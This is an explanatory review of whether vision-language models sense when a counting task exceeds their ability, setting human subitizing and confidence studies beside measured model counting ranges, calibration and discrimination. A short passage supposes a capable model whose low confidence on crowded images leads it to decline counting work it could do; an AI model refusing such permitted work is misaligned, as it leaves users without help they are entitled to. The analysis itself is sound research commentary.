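# Do vision-language models know when a counting task exceeds their ability?

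## Counting limits and what it takes to know one

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides the models' work into three steps: encoding the pixels and words as lists of numbers, processing those numbers together, and decoding the result into an answer. "How many apples are in this picture?" is among the simplest questions a user can ask, and a person can check the answer by counting carefully.

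Many vision-language models count a handful of objects well and a crowd badly, as people do when they have only a moment to look. But a user sees "37" presented in the same way as "3", with no sign that the larger count is less reliable. The error would do less harm if the model added a warning or declined to answer. Its ability to give that warning depends on whether its internal state reflects that its counting has become unreliable.

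People can judge how many objects they see in three ways. Subitizing is fast, nearly error-free recognition of up to about four objects. Serial counting goes through the objects one at a time and is exact as long as the counter has time and keeps track. Estimation judges a larger number without going through the objects. Response times distinguish subitizing from counting. *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation* reports that each extra object adds around 50 to 80 milliseconds to response time in small sets and 200 to 300 milliseconds in larger ones, where the pace is roughly that of an adult reciting numbers aloud. Estimates follow Weber's law, which means their spread grows in proportion to the quantity. Verma and Sengupta (2023), in *Emergence of behavioral phenomena and adaptation effects in human numerosity decoder*, cite a Weber fraction of about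 0.25, which means an observer can just tell 20 objects from 25, or 40 from 50.

Researchers disagree about where subitizing ends. Gosling, Demeyere and Dowker (2023), in *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury*, list proposed limits from three items to six. Researchers also disagree about whether subitizing is a separate ability. Verma and Sengupta point out that a single noisy estimator with a Weber fraction of a quarter could already tell three objects from four, since a quarter of four is one, and would look exact on small sets. There is less dispute about the feature most relevant to the comparison with models. *Over-Specification of Small Cardinalities in Referential Communication* notes that people grasp small sets with confidence as well as speed, an ease that disappears when they see fifteen dots.

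### From image to number word

Several counting experiments use Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models with the usual construction. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it has a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and a large language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The merger then compresses every block of two by two patches into one visual token, the unit that the language model works with. One token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a 512 by 512 picture becomes 256 tokens.

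Tokens do not match objects one to one, since a large apple covers dozens of tokens and several small dots can fall inside a single one. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* by testing models on drawings of black and white stones on a game board, with each stone sized to fill exactly one token.

The visual tokens enter the language model together with the words of the question. The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next piece of text, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asked for a count, it might give "7" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.3 and divide the rest among other tokens. If it selects "7", the user sees the same digit as they would if its probability had been 0.99.

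Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced how a count passes through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an earlier model of the same line with 28 layers. They made 100 pairs of dot images that differed only in the number of dots. They then ran the model on one image of a pair, replaced some of its internal values with those from the other image, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Replacing the values at the image tokens changed the answer in the layers before the fifteenth. From layer 15 on, the influence of the image tokens dropped sharply and passed to the last token of the prompt, which marks where the reply begins. The influence of that token peaked at layer 23. Information from across the image thus collects at one position, and the correct number became the top candidate only in the last two layers.

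Pang and colleagues divide the same process into three functions: registering the separate objects, forming some sense of how many there are, and attaching the right number symbol to that quantity. Errors can arise at any stage. If the error is in naming the number, the earlier layers may still contain usable information about the quantity even though the model's answer is wrong.

No step in this process goes through the objects one at a time. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as having a number sense but no counting routine. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can imitate a routine, for instance by listing the objects it finds, and its answer then depends on the list as well as the picture. Either way, the model produces a number without having to check whether it is reliable.

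### Four places where a limit could show

A model can "know" a limit in a modest sense that experiments can test. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a study of text-only models, counts a model as monitoring itself if some signal in it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This definition doesn't require a separate self-observing part and makes no claim about awareness. Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging how well one is doing, from control, which is acting on that judgement. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model could show that it knows its counting limit through either monitoring or control, and experimenters can look for evidence in four places.

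An advance prediction is the accuracy a model states for a kind of question before it answers any. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) describe a kind of task to the model, show it a few example questions with their images, and ask what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. Only an advance prediction lets a user decide, before giving the model any work, whether to rely on it. The prediction covers a whole class of images, so it can be accurate even if the model cannot identify which answers will be wrong.

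Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses, in words or as a percentage, with its answer or right after it. Anyone with access to a chat window can collect it, but it is coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78 percent of replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on three round numbers, so stated confidence can hardly show a gradual loss of certainty between, say, five objects and fifteen.

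Answer probability is the probability a model computes for the words or digits of its answer. When an answer takes several tokens, Kim and Moon use the geometric mean. If a model writes "12" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the answer probability is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Because the model does not have to describe its own state, habits of polite or assertive phrasing less easily distort this signal. However, Cacioli warns that it partly measures fluency. It can also be misleading in counting, because a model that divides its probability evenly among 36, 37 and 38 gives each a low value, although any of the three would be an excellent estimate. In addition, only two of the six proprietary models in Kim and Moon's study returned these probabilities.

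The last kind of evidence is the model's behaviour. A model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that nobody could determine the number from the image. It can also pass the image to a stronger system, zoom in, or list objects instead of guessing. Psychologists call this control, and it is what ultimately protects a user. But cautious behaviour does not necessarily show that a model knows its limits, because training can make it cautious about crowds in general without giving it any estimate of its own accuracy. Conversely, Liu and colleagues report that language models often contain information that predicts their failures but do not adapt to it.

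Kim and Moon compared advance predictions, stated confidence and answer probabilities in the same models and found that they carried different information, so a result for one of these signals may not hold for the others. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) uses small classifiers to recover information directly from a model's internal activations. That information helps a user only if someone builds a tool to extract it or if it affects what the model says or does.

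### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. These are the more common names for what *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of chatbots with people, calls absolute and relative accuracy, respectively.

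Calibration error measures the first. Sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence. In each group, take the distance between that confidence and the share of right answers. Then average the distances, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero means perfect calibration. In practice, researchers often merge nearby confidence values into one group.

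The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves down the confidence scale. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

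Suppose a model answers questions about 200 images. Half show few objects, and it gets 98 of those 100 right. The other half show many, and it gets 20 of those 100 right. Overall it is right on 118 of 200, or 59 percent. Its scores depend on what it states:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error (points) | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on every image | 36 | 0.50 |
| 59% on every image | 0 | 0.50 |
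| 98% on small counts, 20% on large | 0 | 0.90 |
| 95% on small counts, 94% on large | 38.5 | 0.90 |

A constant confidence of 95 percent is 36 points above the true rate. A constant 59 percent removes that error but is still useless for judging a particular image, because it is 39 points too low for every small count and 39 points too high for every large one. Cacioli makes the same criticism of calibration error, using the example of a model that states 90 percent confidence on every question and is right on 90 percent of them. The model gets a perfect score, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

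Stating 98 percent for small counts and 20 percent for large ones matches the accuracy in each group and also separates right answers from wrong ones. There are 118 × 82 = 9,676 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 98 × 80 = 7,840 of them, the right answer comes from a small count and the wrong one from a large count, so the right one has the higher confidence. Another 1,796 pairs are ties, which count half and add 898. The total, 8,738, divided by 9,676 gives an area of 0.90. The confidences in the last row of the table differ by only one point but give the same area, because the measure depends only on order. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the extreme case, a participant who states 100 percent for every right answer and 99 percent for every wrong one. Discrimination is then perfect, but anyone who takes the percentages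 at face value will believe every wrong answer.

The area also depends on which images are in the test. In the example, all of the 0.90 comes from the contrast between small and large counts. If the test contained only the large counts, the same model would state 20 percent throughout and score 0.5. Servajean and Servajean raise a related objection to comparing models by this measure, which is that a model's accuracy on the task affects how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. They recommend meta-d′, a statistic from psychology that corrects for this. But meta-d′ suits tasks with two possible responses, and Cacioli argues that it has no clear meaning when answers are open-ended, as they are when a model may write any number. For counting, the safest procedure is to plot accuracy and confidence side by side against the number of objects and use the summary scores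 as a supplement.

### Three tests for a comparable drop

A model shows something comparable to the human loss of confidence on larger sets if three things hold:

1. Its accuracy breaks at some number of objects.
2. Its confidence falls near that number.
3. The fall follows this model's own limit, and not just a general belief that large numbers are hard.

A model's confidence can reflect its counting limit only if its accuracy drops at some number of objects. Jia and colleagues measure this limit as R80, the largest number of objects up to which a model's exact answers stay right at least 80 percent of the time. They read R80 off a fitted accuracy curve that can fall or stay level as the number of objects grows but cannot rise, so a model that fails at 12 objects does not get a higher limit from a lucky run at 25. *Delayed development of basic numerical skills in children with developmental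 dyscalculia* uses a similar method for people, fitting piecewise regressions, which are lines that change slope at some point, to set each child's subitizing range at three or four dots. The human limit is of a different kind, because a person with enough time can count fifteen dots correctly. Beyond four dots people get slower, but their accuracy drops only when they see the dots too briefly to count them. A model that answers immediately is comparable to a person who gets only that brief look.

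The second requirement is that confidence drop at the right number and by the right amount. Suppose a model has a counting range of 7. If its stated confidence is 95 percent for every number up to 50, the user gets no warning. If its confidence starts to fall only at 40, the user gets no warning between 8 and 39, where it is most needed. If it starts to fall at 3, the user is led to reject correct answers. A drop from 95 to 90 percent while accuracy falls from 98 to 20 percent is in the right direction but far too small, even though the area under the ROC curve might look excellent. Judging the drop therefore requires measuring both calibration and discrimination, at enough different numbers to show where confidence starts to fall.

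The hardest requirement to establish is that a model's confidence follows its own limit. Larger sets are harder for people and most models to count, and this is widely documented in text. A model could therefore lower its confidence whenever a picture looks crowded and be roughly right without any information about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for language models in general, lower confidence on questions that seem difficult may improve reliability in practice without reflecting self-knowledge. Cash and colleagues draw on an older account of human confidence, which separates cues in the task, such as the difficulty of the material, from cues in the experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came to mind. They argue that chatbots almost certainly have the first kind and lack the second. Answer probability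 is the closest thing a model has to a cue from its own performance, which is a reason to examine it separately from what the model states.

Differences between models make the distinction testable. Jia and colleagues measured a counting range of 7 dots for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If both models lost confidence at around ten objects, the drop would be close to the weaker model's limit by coincidence and far below the stronger model's. If they knew their own limits, each would lose confidence near its own. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy better than other models' accuracy does, as Kim and Moon do.

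There is reason to expect many models to fail here. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 text models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. On the factual questions, the models' confidence mostly followed a shared estimate of which items were difficult. After adjusting for differences in overall accuracy, one model's greater confidence barely predicted whether it would do better than another. These were text questions answered with yes or no, so the result may not hold for images, where each model can make its own perceptual errors.

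A general belief that crowds are hard to count would still help a weak model by leading it to hand over many of the photographs it would miscount. The belief becomes a problem as models improve, because a model that can count 150 dots but still has low confidence at ten will decline work it could do.

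## How human confidence changes as sets grow

In 1871 the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons tested how many objects a person can take in at once, using himself as the subject. Shawcross (2015), in *Jevons'es Data*, quotes the method. Jevons put a shallow round box, 4½ inches across and lined with white paper, in the middle of a black tray. He threw black beans towards it, so that an unpredictable number fell in. The moment they came to rest he guessed how many were in the box, then counted them and wrote down both numbers.

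He never made a mistake with three or four beans. With five he was wrong on 5 percent of throws. Six beans came up 147 times, and he called them six 120 times, five 7 times and seven 20 times, so he was right on 82 percent. From the table as a whole he derived a rule for the average size of his error, in beans, when n beans were in the box:

average error = 0.116 × (n − 4½)

For six beans the rule gives 0.17, close to the 0.18 Jevons recorded, and for fifteen it gives 1.2. He had few throws at either end of the range: three beans came up only 23 times and fifteen only 11 times, compared with 156 times for seven. Someone who misjudged three beans on 5 percent of throws would still have about a 30 percent chance of judging all 23 correctly. The experiment shows where accuracy breaks down, but Jevons recorded only his estimate and the true count for each throw, not how sure he felt.

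Later researchers attributed the break to two processes. According to *A probabilistic model for the discrimination of visual number* (van Oeffelen and Vos, 1982), Taves concluded in 1941 that people use one mechanism for up to seven dots and another for larger fields. In 1949 Kaufman, Lord, Reese and Volkmann named the small-number process subitizing. Their observers gave direct reports of number, which means they stated a number after a look too brief for counting.

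This report relies on later accounts of the 1949 study for its findings on confidence. Thomas, Phillips and Young (1999), in *Comparative cognition*, give the exposure time as 200 milliseconds. They explain that Kaufman and co-authors used "subitizing" for the accurate, rapid and confident judgements people made of up to about six dots, and "estimation" for the slower, less accurate and less confident judgements they made above six. Portley and Durgin (2019), in *The second number-estimation elbow*, report that the study's response times were short for very small sets, rose steeply beyond four dots and levelled off somewhere between six and ten. Responses therefore began to slow at slightly smaller sets than the study's six-dot boundary.

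Neither account gives the confidence ratings or explains how the experimenters collected them, so it is unclear how much confidence dropped or whether it dropped at a single set size. If confidence is part of the definition of subitizing, the claim that people are confident when they subitize is also partly true by definition. Testing this claim properly requires plotting confidence against the number of objects.

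In *High confidence and low accuracy in redundancy masking*, Yildirim and Sayim (2022) showed 12 students three to seven short lines for 150 milliseconds, to one side of where they were looking. After each display, the students typed the number of lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. As the number of lines rose, confidence fell and answers became slower and more varied. Yildirim and Sayim treat this pattern as typical, citing the 1949 study and *The role of attention in subitizing* by Railo, Koivisto and colleagues (2008).

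This experiment provides direct evidence that confidence declines across the range where exact recognition gives way to estimation, but weaker evidence that it drops suddenly. The smallest set had three lines, so the experiment could hardly show confidence staying high from one to four lines and then dropping. It also tested peripheral vision, where people make errors on small sets that they would avoid if they looked straight at them.

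### Is subitizing just precise estimation?

If people use the same noisy estimator for sets of all sizes, their confidence could fall smoothly as the noise grows, with no boundary to notice. If they have a separate process for small sets, their confidence could change at the point where sets become too large for it.

Weber's law makes the single-estimator idea easy to test on paper. Suppose a person's estimates form a bell curve around the true number n, with a standard deviation of 15 percent of n, and the person reports the nearest whole number. The report is exactly right when the estimate lands within half a unit of n. The chance of that is

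P(exact) = 2Φ(0.5 / 0.15n) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Objects | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of the exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 42% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 13% |

People are nearly perfect at judging sets of four, while this estimator gets them wrong two times in five. Jevons correctly judged 82 percent of his throws of six beans, about twice the rate in the table.

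A smaller spread narrows the gap but does not close it. Van Oeffelen and Vos argued for a single mechanism, concluding that the subitizing range is a special case of the general ability to tell numbers apart. Their model places numbers on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere. They set the noise so that an observer names seven dots correctly half the time, as earlier studies had often reported. Under their formula, an estimator that matches people at seven dots would still be correct only about 88 percent of the time for three dots and 76 percent for four.

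The same calculation weakens the argument, which Verma and Sengupta set out, that a Weber fraction of a quarter is enough to make small sets look error-free. By van Oeffelen and Vos's definition, an observer can "just tell" two quantities apart when they get about 75 percent of forced choices right. An observer who can just tell three from four would therefore still make many mistakes.

In *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (2008), Revkin, Piazza and colleagues tested whether subitizing is just precise estimation. Under Weber's law only ratios matter, so telling 10 dots from 20 should be as easy as telling 1 from 2, and 30 from 40 as easy as 3 from 4. They asked 18 adults to name the number of dots in sets of 1 to 8 in one task, and in sets of 10, 20 and so on up to 80 in another, with only those round numbers as answers. If subitizing is just precise estimation, people should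 name 10, 20, 30 and 40 dots as well as they name 1 to 4.

A flickering mask followed each display and participants had one second to speak, which prevented counting. They also saw labelled examples and got feedback after every trial, because people without this training tend to underestimate large sets. The researchers discarded the first half of the trials as practice.

In the task with 1 to 8 dots, participants made almost no errors up to four dots, but errors rose steeply from five. In the task with 10 to 80 dots, errors were already frequent at 20 and 30. Overall, participants were wrong on 21 percent of trials in the first task and 51 percent in the second. The scatter of their answers, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average answer, was 0.05 in the first task and 0.23 in the second. It jumped between four and five dots, with no similar jump between 40 and 50.

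Revkin and colleagues also measured how finely each person could compare two large sets. People with sharper discrimination made fewer errors on most of the large sets and on five to seven dots, but not on one to four. Their subitizing ranges, which averaged 4.38, had almost no correlation with their discrimination (−0.03). A sample of 17 people is too small to exclude a moderate link, and the contrast between the two tasks is much stronger evidence.

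People have far more practice naming three dots than thirty, and the training may not have removed that advantage. But familiarity does not easily explain why precision drops sharply between four and five, since everyone uses both numbers constantly. A defender of the single estimator could instead propose that its noise is much lower for sets of up to four. Revkin and colleagues answer that this still treats small numbers as a special case, and it is hard to see what would distinguish it from a separate process for small sets.

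How well people judge small sets also depends on attention. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, gave people a second task to do while they judged number. As the second task became more demanding, accuracy fell severely for small sets and also fell for larger ones. They took this as support for a single mechanism that needs attention. Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010), in *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*, found that a heavy load made judgements of small numbers about as imprecise as those of larger ones. They suggest that estimation works across the whole range and that attention adds precision for small sets. Their proposal fits Revkin's results better, since it explains both why four dots are normally so easy and why that ease can disappear.

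### Why the limit moves

The subitizing limit depends on the task, and viewing time alone can shift it. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* varied the delay before a mask appeared and found that people needed 32 milliseconds to enumerate one item with 75 percent accuracy, 73 for two, 110 for three and 209 for four. In a separate estimation task, people were right about 80 percent of the time regardless of viewing time.

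The estimated limit also depends on the criterion. Revkin's figure of 4.38 is the point where a curve fitted to response times bends. Kaufman's limit of six may include some rapid counting. Portley and Durgin cite a proposal that true subitizing stops at four and that people then count quickly up to six or seven, which would fit the response times from 1949.

Thomas and colleagues found a much higher limit by making the question easier. They told each participant that every slide would show one of two neighbouring numbers of dots, such as seven or eight, and asked which it was. Each slide appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. To pass, a participant had to get 90 percent right in a run of 20 trials, with up to 200 trials to do it. All 20 participants passed when telling four dots from five, 17 when telling six from seven, 8 when telling seven from eight and 2 when telling ten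 from eleven.

The two successes at telling ten dots from eleven don't show that anyone recognised eleven dots exactly. The estimator with a 15 percent spread would get that choice right about 62 percent of the time, and over 200 trials it would sometimes produce a run of 18 correct answers in 20 by luck. Still, the experiment shows how much a limit depends on which answers are allowed. A person who can reliably say "eight, not seven" may be much less reliable when any number is possible.

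Another change occurs near 20 dots. Portley and Durgin showed 20 students sets of 1 to 224 dots for 400 milliseconds and asked them to estimate the number as exactly as possible. The average estimates were roughly right up to about 20 dots. Above 20, they were increasingly too low, growing with about the square root of the true number, so doubling the dots raised the average estimate by only about 40 percent. Another 20 students, who saw only sets of more than 25 dots, underestimated less steeply.

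The relative scatter of estimates was very low up to four dots, rose between four and 20, and then levelled off at about a quarter of the average estimate. Jevons's rule implies a similar rise, from an average error of 3 percent at six beans to 8 percent at fifteen. So Weber's law, under which relative scatter stays constant, describes sets above about 20 better than those just past the subitizing range. A person whose confidence tracked their reliability would keep becoming less confident as sets grew from five objects to 20.

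How much confidence people should lose as sets grow depends on what they are confident about. The estimator in the table has a 90 percent chance of naming the exact number at two objects and a 13 percent chance at 20, but its chance of estimating within 20 percent of the truth is 82 percent at both sizes. Someone who takes "How sure are you?" to mean "Are you close?" could reasonably give the same rating for a dozen dots as for a hundred. Neither kind of confidence necessarily reflects a steady bias, because someone who always underestimates by a third can be perfectly consistent.

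Response speed is a poor substitute for confidence over the whole range of set sizes, because a quick answer can mean either that there were three dots or that there were far too many to separate. *Different reaction times for subitizing, estimation, and texture* reports that response times rise quickly above four dots but fall again when a display is tightly packed with very many dots.

### Sensing the error in a single answer

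People, like models, could be less confident about larger sets only because they believe that large sets are generally hard to count. Experiments can rule that out by holding the number of items fixed and checking whether people are still less confident when their answers are less accurate.

In Balcı and Duyan's *Numerical error monitoring* (2018), participants listened to a rapid series of beeps and stopped it when they thought it had reached a target of 7, 11 or 19. They then judged how close they had come and whether they had stopped too early or too late. According to *To subitize or not to subitize*, the Psychonomic Society's article about the study, each beep lasted 60 milliseconds, the gaps varied between 300 and 600 milliseconds, and participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high before choosing "over" or "under".

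For every target, the judgements rose with the number of beeps participants actually let play. People who overshot tended to know it and had some sense of by how much. A general belief that 19 is harder than 7 cannot explain this result, because the target stayed the same within each comparison.

Participants may have judged their errors by elapsed time rather than by number, since more beeps take longer. For the target of 11, the number of beeps predicted their judgements better than elapsed time did, but for 19 the two predicted them equally well. Balcı and Duyan (2019), in *Metric error monitoring in the numerical estimates*, therefore repeated the test with items that appeared all at once, so that a larger number no longer took longer to present. People could still sense the size and direction of their errors.

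Why would someone who knows that an answer is too high not give a lower one in the first place? The Psychonomic Society's article mentions a possible explanation from Balcı and Duyan's earlier work, that people check their answers through a separate process that becomes available only after they respond. If so, asking for a second judgement can bring out information that did not shape the first.

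Children show a simpler version of the ability. Baer and Odic (2020) review earlier work in *The Relationship Between Children's Approximate Number Certainty and Symbolic Mathematics* and report that five-year-olds can bet sensibly on whether they have just compared two sets of dots correctly. In their own experiment, they gave 72 children aged four to six a choice between an easier and a harder comparison, with coins for correct answers, to see whether the children would pick the one they were more likely to get right.

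This design avoids a common problem with confidence scales, since a child who feels sure of everything still has to choose. In the previous section's terms, it measures discrimination but not calibration. However, every child finds sets in a ratio of three to one easier to compare than sets in a ratio of nine to eight. A child can therefore choose well by seeing which problem is easier in general. This makes a good choice weaker evidence that the child can detect their own errors than good performance with Balcı and Duyan's fixed targets.

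### Where confidence goes wrong

In perception, confidence usually follows accuracy. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev reviews a growing set of exceptions, where people are more confident in one condition than in another but no more accurate, or even less accurate. Several experiments on number have found such exceptions.

With the smallest sets in Yildirim and Sayim's experiment, students were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. When three upright lines stood side by side, away from the centre of gaze, students reported only two on 80 percent of trials, with an average confidence of 3.5 out of 4. On the 18 percent of trials where they correctly reported three, their confidence averaged 2.9.

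The lines were far enough apart to distinguish, since every participant in a preliminary test had reported two lines at the same spacing. Yildirim and Sayim attribute the loss to redundancy masking, a tendency of the visual system to drop items from a repeating pattern. When they stacked the lines vertically, students reported two on 32 percent of trials and three on 47 percent, with nearly equal confidence in both answers. They conclude that confidence followed how the display looked rather than how well people did, so students were confident in answering "two" when the side-by-side lines looked like two.

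This also limits what we can conclude from the overall decline in confidence. Across the side-by-side displays, students were most confident about three lines, but missing one line of three is a larger relative error than they typically made with five, six or seven. A person can be less confident about larger sets, as expected, and still be most confident in an answer that is a third too low.

People fail differently when some objects are hidden. Men, Altin and Schütz (2023), in *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects*, showed 44 people two game boards for two seconds and asked which board held more pieces and whether their confidence in the answer was high or low. Sometimes a green mesh covered part of one or both boards. Since the mesh could hide pieces, people had less information and should have been less sure.

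People were least confident when the two boards seemed about equal. In those cases, they rated their confidence "high" about 29 percent of the time with both boards in full view, 27 percent with both partly covered and 24 percent with one covered. These differences are small enough to be chance. Most participants said afterwards that the mesh could have hidden some pieces, so they hadn't overlooked the possibility.

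People also underestimated the number of hidden pieces. Their choices implied about 1.5, but they should have allowed for 2.7, given the density of the visible pieces and the area covered. In a second experiment, which asked for direct estimates, people judged the number of visible pieces fairly accurately, then assumed about two hidden ones regardless of the size of the mesh or how many pieces they could see. A third experiment showed that they could also judge the covered area well, so they had the information for a better estimate but did not combine it.

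The layout of fully visible dots can mislead people too. Bradford, Maniscalco and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition during illusory evidence manipulation*, asked 50 people which of two patches, each with 11 to 32 dots, held more. They varied how widely the dots spread, measured by the area inside a band stretched around the outermost dots, and increased the dots' total surface area along with the spread. A patch with a wider spread looked more numerous, so people did better when it had more dots and worse when it had fewer.

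When the layout agreed with the true number, confidence rose and fell with how different the patches appeared, but it departed from that pattern when the layout was misleading. These preliminary results, from a conference poster, suggest that an illusion can affect a person's answer and their confidence differently, so correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

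## Where exact counting ends in current models

In 2024, models appeared to stop counting accurately at about the same number of objects as people who get only a brief look. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two other leading models of the time on pictures of 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six.

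Campbell and colleagues attributed the limit to what psychologists call the binding problem. A system that uses the same resources to represent several objects at once can mix up their features, unless it attends to the objects one by one. For example, people who glimpse a green square and a red circle and have to answer quickly sometimes report a red square. If interference between objects also limits counting, models should count better when the objects look different from one another. As predicted, accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical.

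The comparison with people was loose, though, because Campbell and colleagues took the human limit of four to six from earlier research and did not test people on the same pictures. They also asked the models to describe each picture before giving a number, which a person glimpsing dots has no time to do. Models' limits have since diverged widely.

### Counting ranges on dots

The most detailed measurements come from Jia and colleagues, who tested nine models in 2026. Their main test has 216 images of equal-sized black dots on a white square. The number of dots is 1 to 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 or 60, and each number appears in three layouts (a nearly regular grid, a random scatter and a set of clusters), with four images of each. Another 56 images show mixed shapes and colours, red dots among an equal number of blue ones, dots that touch, or very small dots. Each model had to reply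 with a single number for how many objects there were, and an answer that was off by one counted as wrong.

R80, the 80 percent limit, is based on a fitted curve that cannot rise as the number of dots increases. Wherever a larger number of dots has a higher share of exact answers than a smaller number, the fit replaces both shares with their average.

Suppose a model sees four images at each of four counts (3, 6, 10 and 15 dots) and gets 4, 3, 4 and 2 right. Its raw accuracies are 100, 75, 100 and 50 percent. The fit averages the middle two to 87.5 percent, which gives an R80 of 10. With one more mistake at 10 dots, both middle accuracies would be 75 percent and R80 would fall to 3.

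A single answer can matter this much in the real data too. Jia and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and two Grok models on a reduced version of the main test that used only some of the numbers and four images of each. They estimated the uncertainty in R80 by repeatedly resampling the images at each number and recalculating it. The intervals below cover 95 percent of the results. The three accuracy columns use the same 240 images for every model.

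| Model | R80 (dots) | 95% interval | Exact, dots | Exact, photographs of 2–10 objects | Exact, photographs of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100–200 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 50–200 | 96% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 6–50 | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 6–9 | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 4–9 | 36% | 71% | 23% |
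| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 3–12 | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 6–7 | 52% | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 6–15 | 54% | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 3–20 | 66% | 74% | 22% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still at or near 80 percent accuracy at 60 dots, so Jia and colleagues gave them another 30 images with 80 to 200 dots. Each dot count had six images, so two wrong answers put a model below 80 percent.

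The order of the weaker models is unreliable. Grok 4.20 has the lowest limit in the table, yet it gave more exact answers on the dot pictures than any model with a limit of 6 or 7. Jia and colleagues also report that every model was close to perfect on up to four dots. Grok's limit of 3 therefore means only that its fitted accuracy had dropped below 80 percent at the next number tested. The intervals probably also understate the uncertainty, because if a model gets all four images of a number right, every new sample drawn from them also gives 100 percent.

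The gap between the top and the middle of the table is much too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's interval ends at 9 dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's begins at 100.

Beyond the range they can count exactly, models mostly count too low, as people do with more than about 20 dots, but their answers are often still reasonable estimates. Flash-Lite gave the exact count for only 36 percent of the dot pictures in the shared set, but its average error was 2.0 dots.

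A limit measured on identical dots may not hold even for other simple pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B has an R80 of 7, but it was right on 14 of 16 pictures of 8 to 40 mixed shapes in several colours. This fits Campbell and colleagues' finding that variety helps models count. The same model was wrong on all 12 pictures of 20, 40 or 60 very small dots.

### Lower accuracy on photographs

Jia and colleagues took their denser photographs from FSC-147, a public collection in which annotators have put a point on each object. They show 8 to 80 objects of 29 kinds. Exact accuracy ranged from 11 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B to 52 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models that saw the full set had 40 photographs in each size group:

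| Model | 8–15 objects | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 70% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash could count 150 dots at the 80 percent standard, but it missed that standard even in photographs of 8 to 15 objects. A useful confidence signal therefore has to reflect the picture as well as the number of objects, because confidence based on number alone would be far too high for photographs or far too low for dots. The model's estimates were still close, with an average error of 5.5 in the group with 61 to 80 objects.

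Part of the shortfall on photographs could come from disagreement about what to count, for example when one apple hides most of another. Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by taking the photographs themselves and counting the objects on the spot, where they could look behind things. They then checked that the objects were countable in the picture. Their test, *CountQA*, has 1,528 questions about 1,001 photographs of everyday scenes, many of them crowded or cluttered.

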